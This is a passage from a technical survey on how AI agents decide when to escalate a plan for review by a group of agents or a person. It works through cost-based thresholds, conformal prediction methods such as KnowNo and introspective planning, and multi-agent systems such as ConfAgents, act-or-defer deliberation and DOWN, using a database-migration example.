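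*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule without a review cost and shows that changing the cut-off can't make an intervention worthwhile if its damage rate is too high. A critic model monitored agents, and when it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic distinguished failures from successes very well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but on questions from HotPotQA the interventions cut one model's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Another model got 57% right without intervention, and between 43% and 54% at each of the six cut-offs the researchers tried.

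The paper recommends estimating the repair and damage rates with a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the intervention. On ALFWorld's household tasks, such a pilot gave a repair rate of about 0.12 and a damage rate of about 0.56. With those rates, the formula implies that intervening helps only if the agent's chance of success is below 0.18. The agent succeeded on 10.7% of the pilot tasks, so intervening was expected to help, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The damage rate is uncertain because the agent succeeded on so few pilot tasks. The interventions also interrupted runs in progress, rather than having a group review a written plan.

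### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The threshold formula generalises a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. As Lin and colleagues restate it, a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a fixed loss $\lambda$, which is less than one half. The best policy is to decline whenever the most probable answer has a probability below $1 - \lambda$. The threshold formula gives the same result when $\lambda = C/L$ and the group repairs every bad plan ($r = 1$) and never spoils a good one ($b = 0$). For the $200 migration, Chow's rule would put the threshold at 0.985 instead of 0.86, so a company that assumed its reviewers were infallible would send them nearly every such plan.

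In research on learning to defer, a system that declines a case passes it to a helper who can also be wrong, so the penalty for declining is no longer fixed. In *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the system hands a case over when its own expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) likewise applies one penalty when the helper errs and a fixed penalty for consulting it. These correspond to $L$ and $C$.

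Suppose the helper ignores the agent's plan, writes its own, and succeeds with probability $q$ regardless of the original plan's chances. Then $r = q$ and $b = 1 - q$, and the threshold simplifies to $q - C/L$. If the helper succeeds 80% of the time, the migration's threshold would be 0.785.

One could train a system to make this choice directly from records of the helper's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that common training objectives based on confidence can fail to find the best rule even with unlimited data. To fix this, they treat "defer" as one more answer the system can give.

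A helper's average success rate can also mislead, because tasks that are hard for the agent are often hard for the helper. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) gave 257 short Python tasks to a small coding model and a larger one from the same family. The small model solved 160 and the large one 208, or 81%. But the large model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, and failed 6 of the 160 that the small one solved. The repair rate is therefore 0.56 and the damage rate 0.04, whereas the average implies 0.81 and 0.19. If asking costs almost nothing, the threshold is 0.94 with the measured rates and 0.81 with the average. If asking costs 30% as much as a failure, the thresholds are 0.43 and 0.51. Using the average would therefore lead to too little escalation when the cost of asking is low and too much when it is high.

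### Risk or the gain from intervening

A more serious objection is that the risk of failure is the wrong quantity to compare with a threshold. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Holistic Trajectory Calibration) describes two situations with the same risk of failure. In one, handing the task to a stronger model would rescue it, and in the other, nobody can complete it any more. A system that uses only the risk has to treat both situations the same way.

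They propose estimating the gain from intervening instead, and Lin and colleagues took that measure from them. Under the assumptions listed above, the net gain from reviewing a plan is

$$L\,\big[r(1-p) - bp\big] - C$$

The threshold formula recommends review whenever the expected gain is positive, but its weakness is that it uses one repair rate for all plans. Suppose that two migration plans each have a 0.62 chance of success. One might fail because it lacks a comparison of the records, and a group would repair 75% of such failures. The other might fail because an outside supplier's export tool is unreliable, and a group could repair only 5% of those failures. The formula uses the average repair rate of 40%, so it sends both plans to the group. If a failed plan loses $200, the actual gains from review are about $48 for the first plan and −$5 for the second.

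To measure how much such differences matter, Zhang and colleagues replayed runs in ALFWorld up to a chosen point and then tried every option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, or quitting. They scored each method by its regret, the average value lost compared with the best option at each point. Routing by the predicted risk of failure had a regret of 0.51. When they trained the same kind of predictor on the same information to predict the value of handing over instead, regret fell to 0.09.

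Calibration couldn't have achieved this. Rescaling a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 and left its regret unchanged at 0.318.

The advantage held up in live runs on 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while routing by risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Handing over every task succeeded on 40%. Some of the improvement may come from quitting hopeless tasks sooner, as the experiment didn't separate this from the effect of better handovers.

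On two sets of questions with one right answer, where the only help was the same model checking its own work, regret fell by at most 0.03. Predicting the gain is therefore worthwhile when help is strong and its benefit varies a lot between cases. It also takes more data, because the outcomes both with and without help must be known. Zhang and colleagues found that a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit in one version of the household test. A company with only 40 such trials could start more simply, by grouping doubtful plans by the source of the doubt and estimating a repair rate for each group.

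### Why the least promising plans shouldn't go to the group

If the repair rate is constant, the formula gives review the highest value for plans with the lowest scores, since they are the most likely to fail. But a plan that is nearly certain to fail may be based on a wrong idea, or the task may be beyond every agent in the group. If the repair rate is lower for such plans, review is most useful for plans with middling scores.

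The table shows expected costs for plans with a loss of $200, a damage rate of 0.05 and a review cost of $3. The repair rates are invented. The table also includes an option that the formula leaves out, holding the plan back, which costs $60 for the delay and extra work.

| Chance of success alone | Repair rate | Run alone | Review, then run | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | $180 | $180 | Hold back |
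| 0.30 | 0.15 | $140 | $125 | Hold back |
| 0.62 | 0.40 | $76 | $55 | Review |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | $40 | $35 | Review |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | $10 | $19 | Run alone |

Review saves nothing on the plan at 0.10 because the repair rate is lower there. If the rate had stayed at 0.40 throughout, review would have cut that plan's expected cost by $68, more than for any other plan in the table.

Escalation therefore needs two cut-offs. The agent acts alone if the plan scores above the upper one, sends the plan to the group if it scores between the two, and does neither if it scores below the lower one. In that last case, the agent can write a new plan from scratch, test the doubtful part on a duplicate database, or take the problem to a person who can change the goal or supply missing information. A new plan gets a new score, which may fall in the middle band.

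There is good evidence that some failures are beyond repair, but it is less clear that a low confidence score identifies them. In Zhang and colleagues' replays, among cases with a predicted risk above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two groups were mixed throughout that range, so a lower cut-off on the confidence score wouldn't have separated them. The company should check on its own plans whether the repair rate falls as the score falls. If it doesn't, the source of the doubt may be a better guide to which plans to hold back.

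### Stakes and reversibility

Someone has to estimate the harm a failure would cause by looking at what the plan does, because a confidence score doesn't measure it. For example, they could go through the plan's steps and work out what it would take to undo each one.

Using a single average for the loss can obscure rare, expensive failures. Suppose that of 100 migrations, 35 fail in ways that cost $50 to undo, and 3 lose customer records at a cost of $2,000 each. The average failure costs about $204, close to the figure used so far. If the group repairs 40% of both kinds of failure, review saves about $31 per plan before its costs. If the group makes the same number of repairs but only to the $50 failures, review saves less than $8 per plan, and it loses money after subtracting about $6 for spoiled plans and $3 for the review itself. Reviewers should therefore look for the expensive failures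 first, even if they find fewer faults that way.

Making a step reversible can be cheaper than reviewing it. The agent could rename the old tables and keep them for 30 days instead of deleting them. If that turned every $2,000 loss into a $50 loss, the expected loss per migration would fall from $77.50 to $19. The saving of $58.50 is nearly three times the net gain from review.

The formula's threshold never rises above 0.89, however large the loss, so a plan with a score of 0.95 would delete the old tables without review, even though nobody can undo the deletion. This limit comes from the damage rate, which the company can lower by narrowing the reviewers' task. If reviewers may only require a check before the deletion and can't rewrite the plan, they might spoil one sound plan in 200. The threshold could then rise to 0.99.

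A fixed rule is safer still, since it doesn't depend on the score being right. Lin and colleagues describe capability gating, in which a system grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations before the run, according to their level of risk. They note that these coarse levels can limit the worst harm even when finer confidence estimates are wrong. The company could, for example, prevent any agent from deleting a table until a program has compared the records, whatever the plan's score. A fixed rule also suits cases where the company couldn't survive a single loss, because minimising the average loss is then the wrong goal.

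### When to decide

The system can decide whether to escalate before the first action, just before an irreversible step, or whenever a revised score drops during the run. Waiting provides more evidence, but it takes time and may let the agent do something that can't be undone. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 recorded interactions for testing safety monitors, measures this timing. Its annotators mark the earliest sign of danger and the point when the harm is triggered, and a monitor should step in between the two.

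Shaikh treats the choice as a problem of optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics concerned with when to stop collecting evidence and act. A small model works through up to $T$ steps and revises its estimated chance of success after each one. It can hand the task to a stronger model that succeeds with probability $q$. Write $\kappa$ for the cost of each further step. If the model had to choose now between handing over and finishing alone, it should hand over at step $t$ when its chance of success is below

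$$q - \frac{C}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}$$

The last term makes an early handover more attractive because it saves the cost of the remaining steps. But this rule omits the option of taking one more step and then deciding. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, where the model compares handing over with finishing. At each earlier step, it compares handing over with the cost of one more step plus the average cost of making the best choices afterwards.

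Waiting is valuable because the model can respond differently to good and bad news, even though the two balance out and leave the estimated chance of success unchanged on average. In Shaikh's simulation of 40 steps, the simple rule starts with a threshold of 0.83 and hands over 62% of the cases at the first step. The best policy keeps its threshold below 0.1 until the end, then raises it to 0.75. It is more accurate (96.0% against 93.4%) and uses less computation. Shaikh warns against reading much into the accuracy figures, because the simulated stronger model does as well on hard cases as on easy ones.

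In the coding test, the small model's estimates ranked its attempts no better than chance at the start (AUROC 0.51) but improved by the end (0.76). With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Letting the small model finish before deciding took 1.4 times as much computation for about the same accuracy. The test didn't include thresholds that change from step to step. It also had no irreversible steps, since half-written code can be thrown away.

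For a database migration, by contrast, the value of waiting depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Suppose the agent carries out the first three steps, which destroy nothing, and then reads the copying tool's log. Half the time the log is clean and the chance of success rises to 0.90; otherwise it contains warnings and the chance falls to 0.34. Reviewing the plan before the run has a net gain of about $21, while reviewing it only after warnings has an average net gain of about $23 and needs half as many reviews. But if the group can repair only 35% of failures at that stage instead of 40%, the gain from waiting falls to about $20 and waiting is no longer better. Waiting until after the fifth step would be pointless because the old tables are gone by then.

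Intervening very early can also do harm. Vasudev and colleagues found that nearly all the damage on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and then abandoned it. They suggest forbidding interventions during those steps. This advice is about interrupting an agent at work, so it doesn't rule out reviewing a written plan before the agent starts.

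For the migration, it makes sense to compare the score with the threshold before the first action, and again, using the evidence gathered so far, before the switch and the deletion. Checking after every step would add false alarms. If each check has an independent 10% chance of stopping a sound plan, five checks would stop 41% of sound plans.

### Limited reviews and uncertain scores

If the group can't review every plan that qualifies, the company should rank plans by their net gain, not by their scores. Suppose there is time for only one of these three, with a repair rate of 0.40, a damage rate of 0.05 and a review cost of $3:

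| Chance of success alone | Loss if the plan fails | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $40 | $7.60 |
| 0.62 | $200 | $21.20 |
| 0.80 | $1,000 | $37.00 |

The plan with the highest score should get the review, because so much depends on it. If reviews take different amounts of time, the company should rank plans by gain per hour of review.

Plans usually arrive one at a time, so the company can't rank a whole day's plans in advance. Instead, it can add the gain from a typical displaced review to the cost of each review. If each review displaces another worth $15, the cost rises from $3 to $18, and the threshold for a $200 loss falls from 0.86 to 0.69. A cap on the number of reviews per plan also needs care. Vasudev and colleagues allowed three interventions per run, and an unnecessary one at the start often led to others until all three were used.

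The gain from review is linear in $p$, so the average gain depends only on the average estimate of $p$, not on how wide the range around it is. The 50 past plans behind the score of 0.62 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.48 to 0.74. With a loss of $200 and a damage rate of 0.05, the net gain is $34 at the bottom of that range and $10 at the top, so review is worthwhile across the whole range. With a damage rate of 0.20, the result runs from a gain of $19 to a loss of $12, so more data on past plans would be worth collecting.

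Small errors in the score are also cheap if the threshold is right. An error changes the decision only when the estimate and the true chance lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and the resulting loss is at most

$$L\,(r+b)\,\big|\hat p - p\big|$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate. This adapts a bound that Shaikh proved for a helper with a fixed success rate. For the migration, an error of 0.02 costs at most $1.80. With the wrong threshold, the same error can cost far more. If the company used 0.7 instead of 0.86, a plan with a true chance of 0.69 and a score of 0.71 would run alone, and the company would miss a net gain of about $15.

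Large errors toward overconfidence are the main danger, because they prevent the review that would have caught them. When Shaikh simulated this by making 30% of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the share of cases handed over fell from 47% to 37%. No threshold on the same score can correct this, but a different source of evidence, such as a rule checker or a second model, might.

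All of these calculations require a price for failure, which some companies can't set, for instance when a lost record would harm a patient. These companies could instead use past outcomes to choose a threshold that comes with a stated statistical guarantee that only a small share of the plans run without review will fail.

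## Thresholds that come with an error guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. It doesn't need an estimate of how bad a failure would be, and it works even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. But each case must be a choice among listed options, with the right option recorded for every past case.

### A cut-off from 99 past cases

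Suppose the company has records of 99 decisions from earlier migrations. For each decision, the agent listed several possible next steps with its confidence in each, and an engineer later marked the right one. The nonconformity score of a past decision is 1 minus the agent's confidence in the right step, so a high score means the agent had low confidence in that step.

The company wants to keep the right option in at least 90% of new cases, an error target of 10%. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

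$$\lceil (99 + 1) \times (1 - 0.10) \rceil = 90$$

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the agent keeps every option in a new case with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. After copying the records, it considers three next steps:

| Next step | Confidence | Passes the cut-off of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the application over | 0.55 | Yes |
| Compare the records with the originals | 0.30 | Yes |
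| Copy everything again | 0.15 | No |

Two options remain, so the agent asks for help. If only one had remained, the agent would have gone ahead with it. The help is valuable here because the agent's first choice skips the comparison.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 past ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. The right option passes the cut-off when that score falls in one of the first 90 positions, which happens 90% of the time. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the agent's confidence scores are, but poor scores lower the cut-off, so more options pass and the agent asks for help more often.

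Stricter error targets need more past cases, with at least 9 for a target of 10% and at least 99 for a target of 1%. With fewer cases, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so the agent has to keep every option.

### KnowNo and its robots

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this trigger for language-model planners with a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps for a robot, and a program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter is the confidence for that option. KnowNo scores letters instead of full descriptions because longer descriptions get lower probabilities. If exactly one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses from the options that passed.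 For example, when someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot asks which one.

The researchers tested KnowNo on physical robots in an office kitchen, where the robot put objects in drawers or bins, and at a table, where it sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. The error target was 15% in the kitchen and 25% at the table. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a set level. They adjusted Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

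| Robot task | Method | Chose the right plan | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for choosing the right plan, with fewer requests for help than Simple Set. It still requested help often, partly because the researchers had made many of the instructions ambiguous. In the kitchen, the robot planned more tasks correctly than it completed. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly.

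When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, the new model favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of content. The robot still got 87% of its plans right, but only by asking for help in 86% of cases.

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, reduced the needless questions by having the model reason about a request before scoring the options. They first gave a model training tasks with the right options marked and had it write an explanation of why those options were right. For a new request, the system retrieves the three most similar examples and shows them to the model. GPT-4 Turbo then produced these results on 200 household requests, many of them with safety risks, at an error target of 15%:

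| Method | Right option kept | Asked for help | Asked when the request was clear | Wrong when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, no conformal step | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The version in the last row asks the model directly which options are valid. It did better than both conformal methods on every measure except the overall rate of asking, but it has no error guarantee. Its advantage could disappear with another model or another kind of request, and the company would have to collect outcomes to find out.

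### What the guarantee leaves open

The error target applies to all cases together, so the error rate can be much higher among the cases where the agent acts alone. In Liang and colleagues' test, KnowNo acted without asking in 22.5% of cases and was wrong in 35.3% of those. These errors made up only about 8% of all cases, which is compatible with a 15% target. A company that wants nearly all of its unreviewed plans to succeed therefore needs a separate check on those plans.

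The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of case. Suppose that 10% of the company's decisions concern migrations and the rest are routine. If the agent keeps the right option in 95% of the routine cases but only 45% of the migrations, the overall rate is 90% and the company has met its target. So the guarantee doesn't mean that the agent has a 90% chance of keeping the right option for this migration. The company could calibrate on migrations alone, if it has enough of them.

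The true rate also depends on which calibration cases the company happened to collect. The 90% is an average over all possible sets of 99 cases, and with one particular set the true rate usually lies between about 83% and 95%. To ensure a rate of at least 85% for 99 out of 100 possible calibration sets, Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, calibrated for about 89% according to their formula. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences of decisions.

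More than one option in a plan can be right, which causes difficulty here as it does for agreement among drafts. If two acceptable options both pass the cut-off, the agent asks a needless question. KnowNo can handle several right options by calibrating on the right option with the highest confidence, but this only ensures that at least one acceptable option is likely to remain. Liang and colleagues tried a method designed for several right answers and found that it kept too many options to be useful.

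### Why the guarantee weakens over several steps

A 10% error target for each step is a weak guarantee for a whole plan, because errors accumulate over the steps. If errors are independent, a ten-step plan keeps the right option at every step only 35% of the time. To guarantee 90% for the whole plan this way, each step would need a 1% target, which means more calibration cases and many more requests for help.

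The rank argument can also fail after the first step. It relies on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases, but the agent's own actions change the cases it sees next. If the agent copies the records badly, it must choose its next step in a database unlike those in the calibration set. Lin and colleagues note that the usual assumption of independent data from one source generally fails for agents that interact with an environment.

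Ren and colleagues solve this by treating the whole sequence of steps as one case. A calibration sequence's confidence is the lowest confidence the model gave to a right option at any step, so a sequence whose right options had confidences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 counts as 0.4. The cut-off calculated from these sequences applies at every step of a new run, and the error target covers the whole run. The calibration sequences assume that every earlier action was right, but this causes no problem, because a run that has lost the right option already counts as a failure.

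This method lowers the cut-off and leads to more questions. In the food-sorting test, which used it, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps. A company would also need new calibration sequences for longer plans, as it would after changing its model or tools.

### Replacing the person with a group of agents

Ren and colleagues' guarantee of task success assumes that the helper always picks the right option when that option is available. They say that help can come from "a human (or any other supervisor agent)". A person who knows which bowl they meant can pick the right option, but a group of agents has to guess, and it can also make the same technical mistakes as the first agent.

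Suppose that the agent keeps the right option in 90% of cases and asks for help in 60%. If the group picks a wrong option in 20% of the cases sent to it, although the right one was available, the guaranteed success rate falls to

$$0.90 - 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.78$$

This figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the group's error rate, which conformal prediction doesn't supply. The company would have to measure that rate on past escalated cases.

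The guarantee still limits the errors the agent makes when it acts alone. The agent can only make such an error if the right option failed the cut-off, which happens in at most 10% of cases on average. Unreviewed errors therefore make up at most 10% of all cases on average, however often the group is wrong.

### ConfAgents: one agent first, then a group

*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind SAUP) uses this trigger to send medical questions to a group. A main agent gives a probability for each possible answer, and the system keeps the answers that pass a conformal cut-off with an error target of 5%. If one answer remains, the system returns it. If several remain, the main agent recruits a specialist agent for each relevant field of medicine. The specialists break the case into smaller questions, look these up in the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, and write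 reports. They can repeat the search up to three times. The main agent then makes the final decision from their reports, without any debate among the specialists.

The tests used 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets, half of them chosen for difficulty. The table shows accuracy and time per question with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. The last column gives the most accurate of four other multi-agent systems.

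| Questions | One agent | ConfAgents | Best other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.7%, 7 s | 75.7%, 66 s | 71.4%, 141 s |
| MMLU (medical) | 76.5%, 4 s | 80.0%, 49 s | 84.4%, 113 s |
| MedBullets | 40.4%, 5 s | 57.7%, 43 s | 57.5%, 109 s |
| AfriMedQA | 58.6%, 4 s | 69.5%, 25 s | 61.1%, 36 s |

ConfAgents was faster than the best other group on all four sets and more accurate on three, though its lead on MedBullets is negligible. A version of ConfAgents that sent every MedQA question to the specialists got 76.5% right and took 193 seconds per question. Selective escalation took a third as long, and its accuracy was less than a percentage point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

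ConfAgents' advantage over a single agent depends on how well that agent is prompted. With GPT-4o on MedBullets, ConfAgents got 70.8% right in 30 seconds. A single agent got 68.5% right in about a second when it saw two worked examples, and 45.8% without them.

The final answers can be wrong much more often than the error target. On MedQA, the target was 5%, but 24% of the final answers were wrong. If the cut-off worked as intended, the right answer was missing from the list in at most about 5% of cases. In at least about 19% of cases, then, the right answer was on the list, but the system chose a different one after consulting the specialists.

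It is also uncertain whether the cut-off worked as intended. Zhao and colleagues calibrate each new question on the past questions most similar to it, instead of on one fixed set. This makes the cut-off more relevant to the new question, but the rank argument no longer applies directly, because the new question determines which past questions it is compared with. They acknowledge that the cut-off may be unreliable for a question unlike any in the record. Their rule also doesn't cover cases where no answer passes, whereas KnowNo asks for help unless exactly one option passes.

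### Act or defer: a group first, then a person

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026, at the ICML machine-learning conference) reverses the order by having the group debate before the system measures confidence. (This team did not write *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*.) Three agents debate every question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system calculates a lower bound on the probability that the group's current answer is right. If the bound is high enough, the system acts on the answer. If it is still too low after the last round, a person decides.

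The bound comes from similar past debates. The system averages the agents' probabilities for each answer and describes the debate by two numbers, the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the second. It then finds the $k$ past debates with the closest numbers at the same round, calculates the share in which the group was right, $\hat q_k$, and makes two deductions:

$$L = \max_k \left[\hat q_k - b_k - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(T m/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right]$$

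The first deduction, $b_k$, allows for differences between the past debates and the new one. The second allows for luck in a sample of $k$ debates. Here $T$ is the maximum number of rounds, $m$ is the number of values of $k$ that the system tries, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that any of the bounds is too high. The experiments used four rounds, three values of $k$ and $\delta = 0.03$. With those settings and invented results, the calculation might look like this:

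| Past debates used ($k$) | Share right | Deduction for differences | Deduction for luck | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 512 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

The system uses the highest bound, 0.84. It comes from the middle row because using more past debates reduces the effect of luck but also brings in less similar cases.

Whether 0.84 is enough depends on the error budget $\beta$, the largest share of all questions on which the system may act wrongly. The budget has three parts:

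$$\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon$$

The first part of the error budget, $\delta$, covers the chance that the bound $L$ is too high through bad luck. The last part, $\varepsilon$, covers error from information lost when a debate is reduced to two numbers, such as whether the agents reached their answer independently or copied one another. The rest of the budget, $\alpha$, is the risk the system accepts when it acts, so it acts if $L$ is at least $1 - \alpha$. With a budget of 0.20 and the experiments' values of 0.03 for $\delta$ and 0.02 for $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $L$ has to reach 0.85. If $L$ is 0.84, the agents debate for another round.

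The guarantee assumes that $b_k$ is large enough and that the two numbers lose no more information than $\varepsilon$ allows. Wang and colleagues provide checks that can reveal a bad choice, but passing them doesn't prove that the choice is good. Doubling $b_k$ reduced the share of questions the system acted on by only one to three percentage points, which suggests that the results don't depend on choosing $b_k$ precisely.

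They tested the method on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with budgets chosen from training data:

| Questions | Acted on | Right when it acted | Wrong actions, share of all questions | Error budget | Errors if it always acted after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% | 33% | 8% |
| ARC (school science) | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% | 22% | 5% |
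| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% | 38% | 16% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% | 31% | 24% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% | 77% | 28% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries and similar) | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% | 76% | 34% |

The system stayed well within its budget on every set. But every budget was larger than the error rate in the last column, so acting on every final answer would have stayed within budget too, and the formal guarantee was too loose to be useful. The system's actual choices were much better than the guarantee required, though a simple confidence threshold tuned to act on the same share of questions was about as accurate. Wang and colleagues present the advantage as choosing the operating point from a stated budget before deployment, instead of searching for a threshold on each task.

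These settings don't allow a much smaller budget. Even if all 512 of the nearest debates had ended in a right answer and $b_k$ were zero, the deduction for luck would lower the bound to 0.92, and the system could act only if the budget were at least 0.13. The formula deducts more than necessary when nearly all past answers are right. An exact calculation for 512 right answers out of 512 would give a bound of about 0.99, so a company that needs a strict error limit would do better to use that.

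### Choosing the order

Starting with one agent saves computation on easy cases. Wang and colleagues' groups stopped after an average of 1.8 to 3.5 rounds on the four sets in the upper part of the table, so they used about 5 to 11 calls per question, including questions that one agent could have answered in a single call. But these groups review every answer, whereas in ConfAgents no other agent checks a wrong answer that the main agent gives with high confidence.

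The two orders also differ in which mistakes the statistics cover. ConfAgents' cut-off applies to the list of answers before the group sees it, so it doesn't account for the group's own mistakes. The act-or-defer bound applies to the group's answer, which the system acts on, so it would include the reviewers' mistakes as long as the past debates are similar enough to the new one.

It would make sense for the company to chain both. The agent runs high-scoring plans alone and sends the rest to the group, which sends a plan to a person if the plan's lower bound is too low. The company has to calculate the bound from past plans that the agent escalated, because these are harder than average. The error budgets also add together, so if up to 5% of all plans can fail after the agent runs them alone, and up to 5% can fail after the group approves them, the total can reach 10%.

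Nobody has tested such a chain on written plans, and the main obstacle would be having too few past cases. Suppose the company has outcomes for 50 escalated plans that the group approved, all similar to the new one, and wants a single lower bound on the success rate, with a 5% chance that the bound is too high. Wang and colleagues' formula subtracts 0.17 from the observed rate to allow for luck, so 50 successes out of 50 would give a bound of only 0.83. The exact calculation would give 0.94. With 45 successes, the exact calculation would give about 0.80, which is the company's threshold.

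## What tests of selective escalation found

The five systems below let one agent answer first and call in a group only when a score indicates doubt. Four of them, like ConfAgents and the act-or-defer method, answer questions that have one right answer, but their thresholds come with no error guarantee. The fifth reviews an agent's decisions in software work, and the only evidence for it is its developer's account.

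### DOWN: debate below a confidence threshold

Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, tested the simplest form of this idea, a method called DOWN. One agent writes an answer with its reasoning, and the confidence score is the average probability the model gave to the response's tokens. If the model's provider doesn't release probabilities, the agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 instead. If the score is above the threshold, the answer stands after a single call. Otherwise, two more agents answer, each with its own score. In a second round, each of the three agents reads the other two responses and their scores, then revises its own response. Either a majority vote picks the final answer, for a total of six calls, or a judge picks it in a seventh call.

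Eo and colleagues choose the threshold from three candidates, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The winner is the one with the highest value of

$$\hat A + \hat S - 15P$$

where $\hat A$ is accuracy and $\hat S$ is the share of questions that skip debate. Both are rescaled so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. The penalty $P$ applies if a candidate's accuracy is clearly below the best one's, or if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of questions skip debate. With the small model Llama-3.1 8B on 229 questions, the rule worked out like this:

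| Threshold | Right answers | Calls per question | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 below the chosen one | 69.9% | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| Chosen | 71.2% | 2.53 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 above the chosen one | 71.6% | 3.53 | 1.00 |

The best and worst accuracies differ by only four questions, but the rescaling makes this difference count as much as the gap between 1.20 and 3.53 calls. Putting the published test results into the formula gives 1.18 for the chosen threshold. The team therefore seems to have picked the threshold on the same questions it used to report accuracy, which favours DOWN.

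The main tests used 756 questions from MuSR (murder mysteries, object placement and team assignments) and 229 from StrategyQA. All the models are now old. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with DOWN's calls per question in brackets; full debate always took six.

| Model | MuSR: one agent | Full debate | DOWN | StrategyQA: one agent | Full debate | DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
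| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.0 | 44.6 | 45.5 (1.50) | 70.7 | 70.1 | 71.2 (2.53) |
| Ministral 8B | 51.1 | 48.5 | 53.7 (1.48) | 67.7 | 70.7 | 68.1 (3.16) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8 | 57.3 | 57.1 (1.80) | 78.2 | 79.0 | 80.8 (1.92) |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 56.3 | 57.3 | 57.8 (1.02) | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.5 (1.07) |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 57.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 (1.28) | 78.4 | 79.9 | 77.7 (2.64) |

DOWN saved many calls and usually matched or beat full debate. But on StrategyQA, full debate beat it by 2.6 points with Ministral and 2.2 points with Qwen. With Qwen, DOWN also did slightly worse than a single agent.

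Eo and colleagues also looked at the StrategyQA answers that changed during debate, after raising the threshold to 0.9 so that more questions would be debated. With Llama-3.3 70B, 87% of DOWN's changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with 40% in full debate. The figures were 66% and 50% with GPT-4o-mini, and 60% and 50% with Qwen. In a group of three different models, full debate did better, with 69% against DOWN's 53%. The paper gives no counts, so readers can't work out the repair and damage rates from these shares. They also can't be simple shares of questions, because Llama's single agent was wrong on only about 45 questions, and no number of corrections up to 45 gives the reported 87.43%. The figures may count each agent's answers separately or average several runs.

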